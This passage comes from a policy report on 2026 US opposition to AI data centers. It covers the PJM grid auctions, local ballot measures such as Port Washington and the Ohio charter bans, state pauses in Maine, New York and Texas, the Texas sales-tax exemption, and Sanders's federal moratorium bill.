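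PJM could do more than either state to change the cost, and governors of both parties have put pressure on it. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases that their data centers cause. Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts, so that other customers don't pay for forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

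PJM has moved partway toward this. In the summer of 2026 it asked federal regulators to approve a special auction to fill the shortfall, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. It also proposed that new large customers either bring additional capacity or accept less reliable service when power is short. Less reliable service could matter more to an AI company than a higher price, because chips earn nothing while they are switched off.

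PJM still planned to hold its next regular auction in December 2026 with data centers included in the forecast. In November the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, warning that customers could otherwise face billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

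## Town referendums in 2026

In April 2026 voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves a veto over large tax incentives for developers. Residents wrote the rule and put it on the ballot by petition, whereas voters in Virginia and New Jersey had only been able to choose between candidates. By mid-November, Americans had voted on 47 local data center measures and favored limits in 46, according to McCauley's (2026) article in the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

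### Port Washington's tax district

Vantage Data Centers is developing a $15 billion campus in Port Washington with OpenAI and Oracle. *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* (2026) gives its size as 1.3 gigawatts, which at full power would match the electricity use of more than a million average homes, and its expected opening date as 2028. Like the fight in Memphis, this one was over a site that a frontier AI company wanted, in this case OpenAI.

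To help bring the campus to Port Washington, the city created a tax incremental district, which pays for development with the taxes it later produces. The city records the property's starting value. As new buildings raise that value, the tax on the increase goes toward the development's costs instead of the usual public budgets. Once the tax has covered those costs, the city closes the district and the full tax goes to those budgets.

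Vantage is paying about $175 million up front for infrastructure, and the city will reimburse it from the campus's property taxes. Great Lakes Neighbors United, the local opposition group, sued over the district, arguing that the reimbursement and interest would exceed $458 million over 18 years and that the project didn't need a subsidy. The city replied that only Vantage's tax money was involved. Both could be right, but if Vantage would have built there anyway, the public is giving up an average of $25 million a year. County judge Adam Gerol dismissed the suit in September 2026 (Schulz 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*).

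The April ordinance requires a referendum before the city creates any new district with a starting value or project costs above $10 million. It passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. But it covers only future districts, so it did not affect Vantage's campus, which already had its district and was under construction.

Business groups had sued in January to keep the ordinance off the ballot. City officials said they largely agreed with the groups but had to hold the vote, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Judge Gerol let the vote go ahead and dismissed the suit in October, though the groups could still appeal, according to Schulz's *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power* (2026).

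The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce, which led the suit, argues that state law already provides for public hearings and a review board, and that the uncertainty of a referendum will send housing and jobs to other towns. The association has a point about the threshold, since a fairly ordinary apartment project could exceed $10 million, which is less than a thousandth of what the campus will cost. But its warning is unlikely to worry residents who want data center developers to go elsewhere. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, chose a narrower rule in November. It applies only to projects above $450 million on a former General Motors site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus (Ballotpedia, 2026).

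The neighbors won another case in early December, when a judge found that the city had mishandled a request for records about the campus. The judge awarded damages to the resident who had sued, as Gaul (2026) reported in *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*. The ruling did not affect construction.

### Monterey Park and Festus

Monterey Park, a suburb of Los Angeles, went further than Port Washington and banned data centers outright. In June 2026, about 90% of voters approved Measure NDC, which the city council had put on the ballot to prohibit data centers in the city's land use plan. That spring, MultiState, a firm that tracks state and local policy, had noted that the prospect of a ban was already discouraging building there.

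In the spring of 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed all the city council members who had voted for a $6 billion data center, according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*. Nobody had publicly named the company that would operate it. As in Warrenton, Virginia, defeating council members doesn't by itself cancel what they approved, but it does show the next council that members can lose their seats for approving a data center.

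Meta plans to build a $1 billion data center in Piqua, Ohio, that could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts. In November, voters there recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it and also passed a ban, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Whether the ban can stop Meta depends on which approvals the company already had, because a permit generally gives a developer rights under the rules in force when it was issued.

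### The measures of November 3

Most of the year's measures were on the ballot on November 3, the day of the midterm elections. In *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, found 42 questions specifically about data centers, in 39 places and eight states. The restrictive side won all 42, with between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%.

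| What voters decided | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding bans, moratoria or conditions on developers | 26 | A ban in Sunbury, Ohio, on sites above 25 megawatts |
| Binding permission for a site or project | 6 | Four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio |
| Advisory support for restrictions | 3 | Questions in Illinois |
| Advisory support for data centers | 7 | Questions in Illinois, New Jersey and Ohio |

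The 32 binding questions changed local law or blocked a change to it. The other ten were advisory, and councils may ignore the results.

The wording of the questions doesn't explain the results. People who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no, which would have helped data centers wherever the measure was a ban. Opponents needed a yes on 29 of the 42 questions and a no on the other 13, and they won votes of both kinds.

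Most news reports used a different count, from Ballotpedia, in which opponents won 40 of 41 measures in ten states. Bonatesta (2026) broke these down by type in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The list includes two measures that also cover other kinds of development, Janesville's and one in Harwood, North Dakota, where data centers had their only win. Excluding both, as Miklian's stricter definition seems to do, leaves 39 measures in eight states. Miklian also includes three questions missing from Ballotpedia's breakdown, two binding restrictions and one advisory question. Fortune counted 45 measures with one loss for opponents, a total Political Wire quoted in *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). Opponents won nearly every measure in all of these counts.

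Harwood, North Dakota, is a weak exception to the trend of towns voting against data centers. The town has about 940 people and already has a multibillion-dollar data center campus project by Applied Digital. The measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve future large projects of any kind, but it would have left the Applied Digital campus alone. Voters rejected it 325 to 105. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure but disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that the residents who proposed the measure blamed its defeat on a campaign against it.

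The restrictions that passed vary widely in strength. Ballotpedia counted five full bans and twelve partial ones, most of the partial ones in Ohio. Three Maine towns adopted moratoria of only six months. Perry, Ohio, now requires developers of hyperscale sites to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks, but it did not pass a ban.

Four more votes were scheduled for December. Two of them, in Clarksville, Arkansas, were on whether the city could issue up to $55 billion in bonds for data center projects, not on whether to allow the buildings. Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on December 15 on banning data centers of 25 megawatts or more, while a developer was preparing to seek the city's approval.

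### Ohio's charter bans

Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures Ballotpedia listed. Opponents there had first tried to amend the state constitution to ban new data centers above 25 megawatts. They needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1, and the amendment did not reach the ballot. But local measures in several towns used the same 25-megawatt limit.

Many of the Ohio measures amended a city or village charter, the local equivalent of a constitution. A council majority can repeal an ordinary zoning ban, but in Ohio only voters can amend a charter. A developer seeking to reverse a charter ban would therefore have to persuade the town's voters, not just four or five council members. The state legislature could still try to limit what towns may ban.

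In Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury chose a 25-megawatt limit, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). This limit would rule out almost any hyperscale campus but allow the smaller server buildings that a hospital or bank might use. The Port Washington campus would use about fifty times the limit. Trapnell lists outright bans in five other places: Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana. Ballotpedia counts only three full bans in the state, probably because it treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

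Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. "These were not just barely wins," Jessica Baker, one of its founders, told Ruddock. She hopes the state government will notice. Some of the towns were trying to stop a project, while others had no project but had watched what happened to their neighbors.

In Trenton, in southwest Ohio, the group Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance collected the signatures for a 25-megawatt limit. Its members celebrated with a cake, as Costello and Nissley (2026) reported in *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*. Donald Trump won 77.0% of Trenton's two-party vote in 2024, and the restriction got 79.7%. In Granville, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%, the restriction got 82.4%.

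These figures imply that many voters in both parties agreed. Suppose the same people voted in both elections, and every Harris voter in Trenton supported the limit. They would have supplied 23 points of the 79.7, so the other 56.7 would have had to come from Trump's 77, or nearly three-quarters of his voters. In Granville, the same calculation shows support from at least half of Trump's voters. These numbers are rough because turnout changes between a presidential election and a midterm, but no plausible change would let Democrats alone account for Trenton's result. Nationally, 29 of the 38 places whose 2024 vote Miklian could match had voted Republican.

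Ohio voters also decided measures other than bans. In Grove City, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day, according to Bonatesta. The rule applies to factories as well as data centers. Two Adams County measures introduced zoning in rural areas, so developers there will now need land with the right zoning. Ashville voters rejected the terms that were to guide the village's negotiations with EdgeConneX, a data center company.

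Wilmington's four questions were referendums, which let residents veto something their council has already done, while an initiative such as Trenton's proposes a new law. Wilmington's council had rezoned four parcels of rural residential land for a $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning and handed in 1,529. In November, voters overturned all four rezonings. This affected a developer more directly than most of the charter bans did, because it removed the zoning that a specific project depended on.

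### Which towns get to vote

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives. For each of these, someone had to draft a legal text, collect signatures and meet a deadline. Most towns where few people object to data centers, or where the objectors aren't organized, never held a vote. The 39 places in Miklian's count are therefore not a representative sample of American towns, and the 42–0 record exaggerates how uniformly the country opposes data centers.

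Several campaigns failed to reach the ballot. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of an annexation and rezoning collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected a petition of similar size because it lacked the legal descriptions of the land. Opponents in Independence, Missouri, wanted a vote on tax incentives for a data center, much as Port Washington's residents had, but a judge ruled that the city's charter did not allow a referendum on that subject. Ballotpedia also describes a petition in Mason, Michigan, against data center rules that residents considered too weak. The city council repealed the rules rather than hold the vote, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass them again.

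Still, selection probably didn't inflate the margins by much. Stanciuc reported that 76% of voters in an NBC News exit poll said they would oppose a new data center in their community, almost the same as the median of 77.2% in the towns that voted. In an October poll of Ohio residents by Bowling Green State University, 71% favored a temporary ban on new construction. Voters also rejected all seven advisory questions that invited them to support data centers, a wording opponents would have had little reason to choose.

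Voters may feel differently about a hypothetical data center than about an actual one that pays for their schools. None of these votes took place in a county like Loudoun, Virginia, where the industry supplies a large part of the budget. Harwood's vote might suggest that people feel differently when their town has a data center project, but Piqua and Port Washington also had projects and voted the other way.

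Which towns hold votes matters more when judging how much construction the votes can stop. A ban in a town that no developer had approached has little effect on the industry, and a developer that loses in a town with organized opposition can look for a town without it. Miklian compares construction in counties with and without early restrictions, which addresses this problem more directly than the election results can.

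### The midterms and the industry's money

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day, and many of their candidates had attacked data centers. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. His reading fits the numbers better. In the exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but people can name several major factors, and many of them would have voted for the same party anyway. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) points out that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were "boosters"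 of AI on its scorecard. That is also weak evidence that AI decided votes, because Republicans in Congress generally supported data centers and it was a terrible year for the party.

The industry's main political group was Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Hashim says it got involved in only one competitive race, for the Senate in South Carolina, and lost. The Republican incumbent there, Darline Graham, received $4.5 million in AI money, according to Newsweek, and her opponent's ads called her "Data Center Darline". An affiliate, Build American AI, focused on Ohio. Ruddock cites an analysis that put its television spending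 at $2.54 million or more.

The industry and its allies argue that data centers bring jobs, construction work and property tax revenue, and that the United States needs them to stay ahead of China in AI. They also say that newer designs use much less water, which is true of Project Blue in Tucson. Staying ahead of China is a national benefit, but the town has to accept the noise and power lines, and the jobs argument is weak once construction ends. Tax revenue is the most persuasive argument, but only where the town hasn't given up much of it. In Port Washington, opponents had made the tax deal itself the issue.

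Nobody knows how the Ohio towns would have voted without the advertising, so the results don't prove it was useless. But a campaign would have had to shift the vote by about 27 points in the median town to change the outcome. South Carolina is also a poor test, because Democrats were defeating Republicans in many states. Hashim still expects the losses to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money, particularly because groups that want stricter AI safety rules did well that night.

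## Maine, New York and Texas: state pauses and tax breaks

A statewide pause would stop a developer from moving to the next town after losing a vote. Legislators in 14 states had proposed one by June 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). Some of the bills set no size limit, and the others set limits ranging from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin. Only the legislatures of Maine and New York passed a pause. Maine's governor vetoed it, and New York's governor issued a narrower order of her own. In August, the Republican governor of Texas, the second-largest data center market after Virginia, also announced a pause.

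| | Maine bill | New York bill | New York order | Texas directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Above 20 megawatts | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more | Every data center in the grid queue |
| Length | Until November 2027 | One year | Until a state review ends, about a year | Until an audit ends, about four months |
| What it covers | State and local permits | Siting, construction and opening | State environmental permits | New grid connections |
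| Main exemption | None for the disputed project in Jay | Projects under construction | Applications already complete | Sites already operating |
| Legal basis | Statute | Statute | Executive order | Governor's letter to regulators |
| Outcome | Governor vetoed it | Governor issued an order instead | Runs to about mid-2027 | Audit reports due by December 10, 2026 |

### A paper mill in Maine

The Maine bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local agencies from issuing permits for data centers while a new council studied their effects. Almost every Democrat in the legislature supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24 because legislators had refused to exempt a $550 million data center project at a closed paper mill in Jay.

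The mill made up about 22% of Jay's tax base when it shut in 2023. The town then spent two years on the data center plan, which would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. Governor Mills expected more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* reported that the developer estimated up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce wrote to Mills in support.

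A statewide pause would have overruled Jay, a town that wanted its data center, and this is the best argument against such pauses. Supporters of the bill didn't believe that Jay was the real reason for the veto. Seth Berry, who runs the group Our Power, called it "a pretext and a poor excuse" in Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). But Mills said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay's project, so legislators could probably have enacted the country's first statewide pause by accepting that exemption.

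The veto stood because legislators didn't have the two-thirds majority to override it. Mills set up the study council herself, according to the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. She also signed LD 713, which bars data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs. Berry predicted that residents would act "community by community", and in November three Maine towns adopted six-month moratoria.

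### New York's order

New York legislators passed their bill on June 4, after cutting the pause from three years to one. The bill also called for a study of data centers' electricity use, water use and effect on utility bills. According to the Rockefeller Institute, the study was due no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law, so the pause would have ended at least six months before then.

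On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide data center pause to take effect. A governor can't change the law by executive order, but can direct how state agencies use the discretion the law gives them. Hochul directed the Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications for discretionary permits from data centers able to draw 50 megawatts or more. The order doesn't affect local permits or applications that the department had already declared complete, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

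One developer wants to build a 635-megawatt data center near Massena, in far northern New York, with 316 diesel generators for backup. The local planning board can keep reviewing the site under Hochul's order, but the developer probably can't get the state air permits the generators need until the pause ends.

The order looks weaker than the bill, mainly because it stops only projects that still need a state environmental permit, while the bill would have stopped construction itself. The bill also had a lower size limit, covering sites of 20 megawatts or more, but this difference hardly matters for AI data centers. The Rockefeller Institute described five proposals in New York, ranging from 180 to 635 megawatts, and either limit would cover all of them.

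The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental review of the whole industry. Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. In late July she had still not decided whether to sign the legislature's bill, which the Rockland County Business Journal expected her to veto.

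Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the investment at stake at $10 billion, the most common figure. This counts projects on hold, which their developers may still build. At least one New York project, a $2 billion data center in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was already stalled in June by a backlog at the state's grid operator.

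In *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium*, the law firm Foley & Lardner expects the order to have little direct effect on national construction because New York had attracted few hyperscale projects in recent years. The firm thinks developers will worry more about other states copying it.

### The Texas audit

Governor Greg Abbott had courted the industry, and in November 2025 he appeared with Google's chief executive at one of the company's Texas data centers. By June 2026, a University of Texas poll had found that 56% of respondents opposed building data centers in their communities, and Abbott was running for re-election. That month he told regulators to make data centers pay for the grid equipment they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026).

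On August 3, Governor Abbott went further and ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection. No project could move forward until the audit was finished. Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, power and water use, cooling systems, owners and plans to limit noise, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

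Abbott sent this order as a letter to the state's utility commission and to ERCOT, the nonprofit company that runs most of the Texas grid. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explained that regulators already had some authority over large customers under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that covers sites of 75 megawatts or more. That authority made the letter easier to carry out, but a later governor can withdraw it more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute.

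The queue needed an audit. It held requests for 474 gigawatts from more than 1,800 projects, over five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. Meeting that demand could mean quadrupling the grid in five years, which Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, called unrealistic in Focal News' *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026). Regulators suspect that many of the projects are speculative, since a developer may apply in several places and build in only one.

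ERCOT had put about 300 of the most advanced projects, roughly 90% of them data centers, into a first group called Batch Zero. It had planned to notify developers on August 7 but suspended the process because of Abbott's order. To stay in the group, a developer must now prove that it controls its site and has ordered equipment, and post $50,000 per megawatt. That comes to $50 million for a gigawatt campus, which would deter a speculator but not a company about to spend billions.

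Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that the first group of projects would not move forward until mid-December, so Abbott's order delayed them by about four months. The net delay may be shorter, since ERCOT had already planned a similar check later in its study. Serious developers might eventually gain time if the audit removes enough speculative projects from the queue ahead of them.

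Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air permits, to pause approvals related to data centers, but permitting continued. Two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott announced the moratorium, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). Abbott lost the election on November 3, and two weeks later the agency was reviewing permits again, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026).

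The air permits matter because a data center with its own gas plant doesn't need to connect to ERCOT's grid. Nearly half of the gas-plant capacity proposed in Texas would power data centers directly, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers, which argues that tighter control of large grid customers has pushed developers off the grid. A pause that covers only grid connections gives developers another reason to build their own gas plants, as xAI did in Southaven.

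In early December, ERCOT was still preparing its audit reports, and the first group was still waiting.

### What Texas doesn't tax

The audit's question about tax breaks concerned a much older policy. Texas charges a state sales tax of 6.25%, but its tax code exempts qualifying data centers from paying it on servers, chips, software, cooling equipment, backup generators and electricity. Office supplies and materials that become part of the building remain taxable. The most generous version of the exemption lasts 20 years and requires a company to invest at least $500 million and create 40 permanent jobs.

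States commonly exempt factory machinery from sales tax too, on the theory that they should tax the finished product and not the tools that make it. But a factory may keep a machine for decades, while an AI company buys replacement servers tax-free every few years because newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

Texas sets no annual limit on its tax exemption for data centers, so the cost depends on how many data centers companies build and how much they spend on chips. Both have grown much faster than forecasters expected. Good Jobs First, a research group critical of business subsidies, found in 2025 that Texas had raised its estimate of the exemption's cost for a single fiscal year from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

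Good Jobs First now projects a cost of about $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock, who doesn't give the period. It is probably two years, because Texas budgets two years at a time and PureSource News attributes a nearly identical estimate, $3.2 billion over two years, to state officials. If so, the exemption costs about $1.65 billion a year, which implies that data centers buy some $26 billion of untaxed goods annually.

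### The cost of one campus

The figures below are for a hypothetical 250-megawatt AI campus in Texas. It costs $10 billion: $3 billion for land and buildings, $1 billion for cooling and electrical equipment, and $6 billion for servers. The operator replaces the servers every five years at the same price. The calculation leaves out electricity, which would add a little to the total.

| Exempt purchase | Price | State sales tax forgone |
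|---|---|---|
| Cooling and electrical equipment | $1 billion | $62.5 million |
| First servers | $6 billion | $375 million |
| Replacement servers, year 5 | $6 billion | $375 million |
| Replacement servers, year 10 | $6 billion | $375 million |
| Total over 15 years | $19 billion | $1.19 billion |

A forecast that counted only the opening purchases would have predicted $437.5 million, a little over a third of the total.

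If the campus employs 150 people permanently, the state would give up $2.9 million per job on the opening purchases and $7.9 million per job over 15 years. If the company created only the 40 jobs the law requires, the 15-year cost would be nearly $30 million per job. At these costs, the case for the exemption has to rest on something other than jobs.

Construction work helps a little. At Scott's ratio of 12 to 30 construction jobs per permanent job, the campus would need 1,800 to 4,500 construction workers. If they worked for 18 months at $80,000 a year, they would earn a total of $216 million to $540 million. That is a significant amount for a rural county, though some of the workers would have had other jobs anyway, and many would leave when the building was finished.

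Property tax is a much better argument. Texas has high property taxes, and local governments there can tax the servers as well as the building. If the servers lose their value evenly over five years and everything else keeps its value, the average taxable value would be $7.6 billion. A combined local rate of 1.8% would then bring in about $137 million a year, or $2.05 billion over 15 years, well above the $1.19 billion the state would give up.

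But local governments often give up much of the property tax too. If they waived 80% of it for the first ten years, their 15-year revenue would fall to about $960 million, less than the state's loss. Texas cities and counties give up $1 billion in local taxes on data centers for minimal job guarantees, according to a November article in The Gilmer Mirror (2026), an East Texas newspaper.

Local governments in Texas collect property tax from a data center, while the state loses sales tax revenue. The state recovers some of that money because it pays less aid to school districts whose tax base grows. The difference in revenue helps explain why a county board may welcome a project that looks like a bad deal to state officials.

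Virginia, which has the longest record with this kind of exemption, has a similar arrangement. The state's legislative auditor found in 2024 that Virginia had recovered about 48 cents in revenue for each dollar of sales tax it gave up. The new tax on data centers' electricity will return some money to the state. Despite the local revenue from data centers, even Loudoun County's board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, Data Center Dynamics reported.

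### Would they have come anyway?

All of these calculations assume that the exemption brought the campus to Texas. If the company would have built there anyway, the state gave up $1.19 billion for nothing. If not, Texas lost no sales tax it would otherwise have collected, and the local property tax was a gain.

Defenders of exemptions have some good evidence. Virginia's auditor estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have happened there without it. Servers are unusually easy to install in another state instead, and most states offer subsidies. A state that was alone in taxing servers could add more than $400 million to the initial cost of the hypothetical campus, and its neighbors would use that difference to court the developer.

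However, that estimate predates the AI boom, and developers now have more trouble finding electricity than cheap land or low taxes. At Cleanview's estimate of revenue per megawatt, the 250-megawatt campus would bring in at least $2.5 billion a year, so the sales tax on its initial equipment would equal about two months' revenue. Revenue isn't profit, but a company that could open a year earlier in Texas would still have good reason to pay the tax. Ordinary data centers earn less per megawatt and would be more likely to leave.

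States could reduce the risk of losing projects by ending their exemptions together. No interstate agreement exists, but politicians in several states have turned against the subsidies at about the same time. Hochul wants to repeal New York's exemption for large data centers, but she needs the legislature's approval. Abbott recommended repeal in June, according to PureSource News, and so did Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general then running for the Senate. Georgia's legislature had already voted in 2024 to suspend new exemptions, but Governor Kemp vetoed the bill.

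The arguments against pauses also start with lost investment. New York business groups warned that Hochul's order could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). A short pause with a known end mostly delays projects, but one with no deadline is harder to plan around, and a developer with land in two states will probably start in the one without a pause. Hochul responds that the state needs time to write rules before the data centers arrive. A government has much less to bargain with once a data center is running, as Memphis found. Nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections in New York in May 2026, and more than 8 of those had joined the queue in 2025.

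The industry's argument about staying ahead of China doesn't oblige any particular state or town to host data centers, and it does little to justify state tax exemptions. If an exemption in Texas draws a campus away from Oklahoma, American companies have the same amount of computing and Texans have less tax revenue. Paxton evidently saw no conflict between countering China and restricting data centers at home, since he proposed barring Chinese technology from American data centers and also banning AI data centers from rural Texas. Supporters of a national pause, such as the one in the federal bill to halt construction, would have to answer the China argument directly.

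### When the state overrules the town

States can also take away local governments' power to refuse data centers. West Virginia did this in 2025 with a law that exempts certified data centers, and the small private power grids built to serve them, from local zoning, noise and lighting rules. As a result, Tucker County residents fighting a proposed data center and gas plant could not use county zoning to block it. The law also leaves the host county with only 30% of the property tax.

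Texas has long limited local refusals by giving counties no general zoning power, so a developer that builds outside city limits usually needs no rezoning. Rural Texans can object to a tax abatement or an air permit, but they can't fill a hearing and ask the county to refuse the land use, as residents did in Pinal County, Arizona. This probably helps explain why they took their anger to the governor's race. Aaron Games, a rancher who feared a power line across his family's land, told a legislative committee that he had always voted a straight Republican ticket and was about to vote for a Democrat.

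Proposed state pauses in Georgia and South Carolina would forbid local governments to approve data centers, even if residents wanted them. A Pennsylvania bill combines a three-year state pause with explicit authority for towns to ban data centers, so local opponents would still have some protection after the pause expired.

### What the new governors have promised

Three governors-elect have called for new pauses. In Maine, Hannah Pingree has the clearest path, since the last legislature passed a bill. The new legislature would have to pass it again and decide what to do about Jay. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms would need the legislature to approve a full construction pause, though she could try to hold up state permits as Hochul did. Neither step alone would cancel the power plants that Georgia's utility commission has approved.

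Texas matters most because so many companies want to build there. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, called his audit a late response and said he should summon the legislature to pass real limits. She has pledged to impose a new moratorium when she takes office in January, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). She could begin the moratorium with a letter like Abbott's, but a lasting pause or a repeal of the sales-tax exemption would need the legislature, which meets that month. If ERCOT keeps to its schedule, Batch Zero will have resumed about a month earlier.

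## The federal bill to halt construction until AI is regulated

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of AI data centers across the United States until Congress passed laws to regulate AI. Developers could not avoid a national pause by building in another state, as they can with a pause in New York or Texas. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill with Sanders and introduced the House version in June.

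The bill has little chance of becoming law while Donald Trump is president. It matters more as an attempt by its sponsors to use the fight over data centers to get AI models regulated.

### Sixteen findings, one data center

Sanders's bill opens with sixteen findings, which explain why Congress is acting but have no legal force. Only one concerns a data center, which Meta is building in Louisiana and which Sanders says will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. None concerns water, noise or household power bills. Six are warnings about jobs, including a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

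Other findings are about human survival. Sanders quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI methods, who sees a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe people out. He also cites a statement by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. Sanders's bill also starts with a ban and sets conditions for lifting it.

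The signers want to ban a kind of AI, and a 2023 open letter that Sanders also quotes asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. His bill would instead stop construction, and companies could go on training models in the data centers they already have. He also cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as open to slowing down, but both said they would want other countries to do the same. The bill wouldn't require that of other countries, though it would put pressure on them through chip exports.

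### What would have to stop

The bill defines an AI data center in two ways, and a site has to meet only one of them. The first definition covers any site where companies develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill does not define that phrase, so a regulator or court would have to decide how small a site could be and still count.

The second test depends on equipment, which an inspector can check without knowing what the computers are doing. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one rack (a cabinet of servers) or cool their hardware with liquid. An ordinary rack draws roughly 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of recent AI chips can draw more than 100, so the test separates the two fairly well. It would also cover some large cloud data centers whose owners planned no AI work. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, so a developer couldn't avoid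 the test by splitting a campus among subsidiaries.

Construction could not "commence or proceed", so the ban would stop half-finished projects, which New York's legislature had exempted. It would also stop the "upgrading" of existing sites, another term the bill doesn't define. The bill counts server racks as part of a data center, which suggests that replacing them with better ones would be an upgrade. On that reading, a campus that normally buys new servers every five years would have to keep its old ones. That could matter as much as the ban on new buildings, because if new chips did three times as much work for the same electricity, a company could triple a site's computing just by replacing its servers.

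The bill sets no fine for breaking the ban, but the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data center's water and energy use, noise, jobs, finances, and agreements with utilities and governments. The reports would include air quality measurements from the edge of each site, which nobody has published for Southaven. They would also disclose deals like Project Blue's, which Tucson residents needed a records request to learn about.

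### What it would take to build again

Under the bill, the ban would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the ban.

| Condition | Related local disputes |
|---|---|
| The federal government approves AI products before release | None |
| AI's economic gains benefit workers and the public | None |
| New data centers don't raise utility bills | Georgia, New Jersey |
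| They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | Tucson, Southaven |
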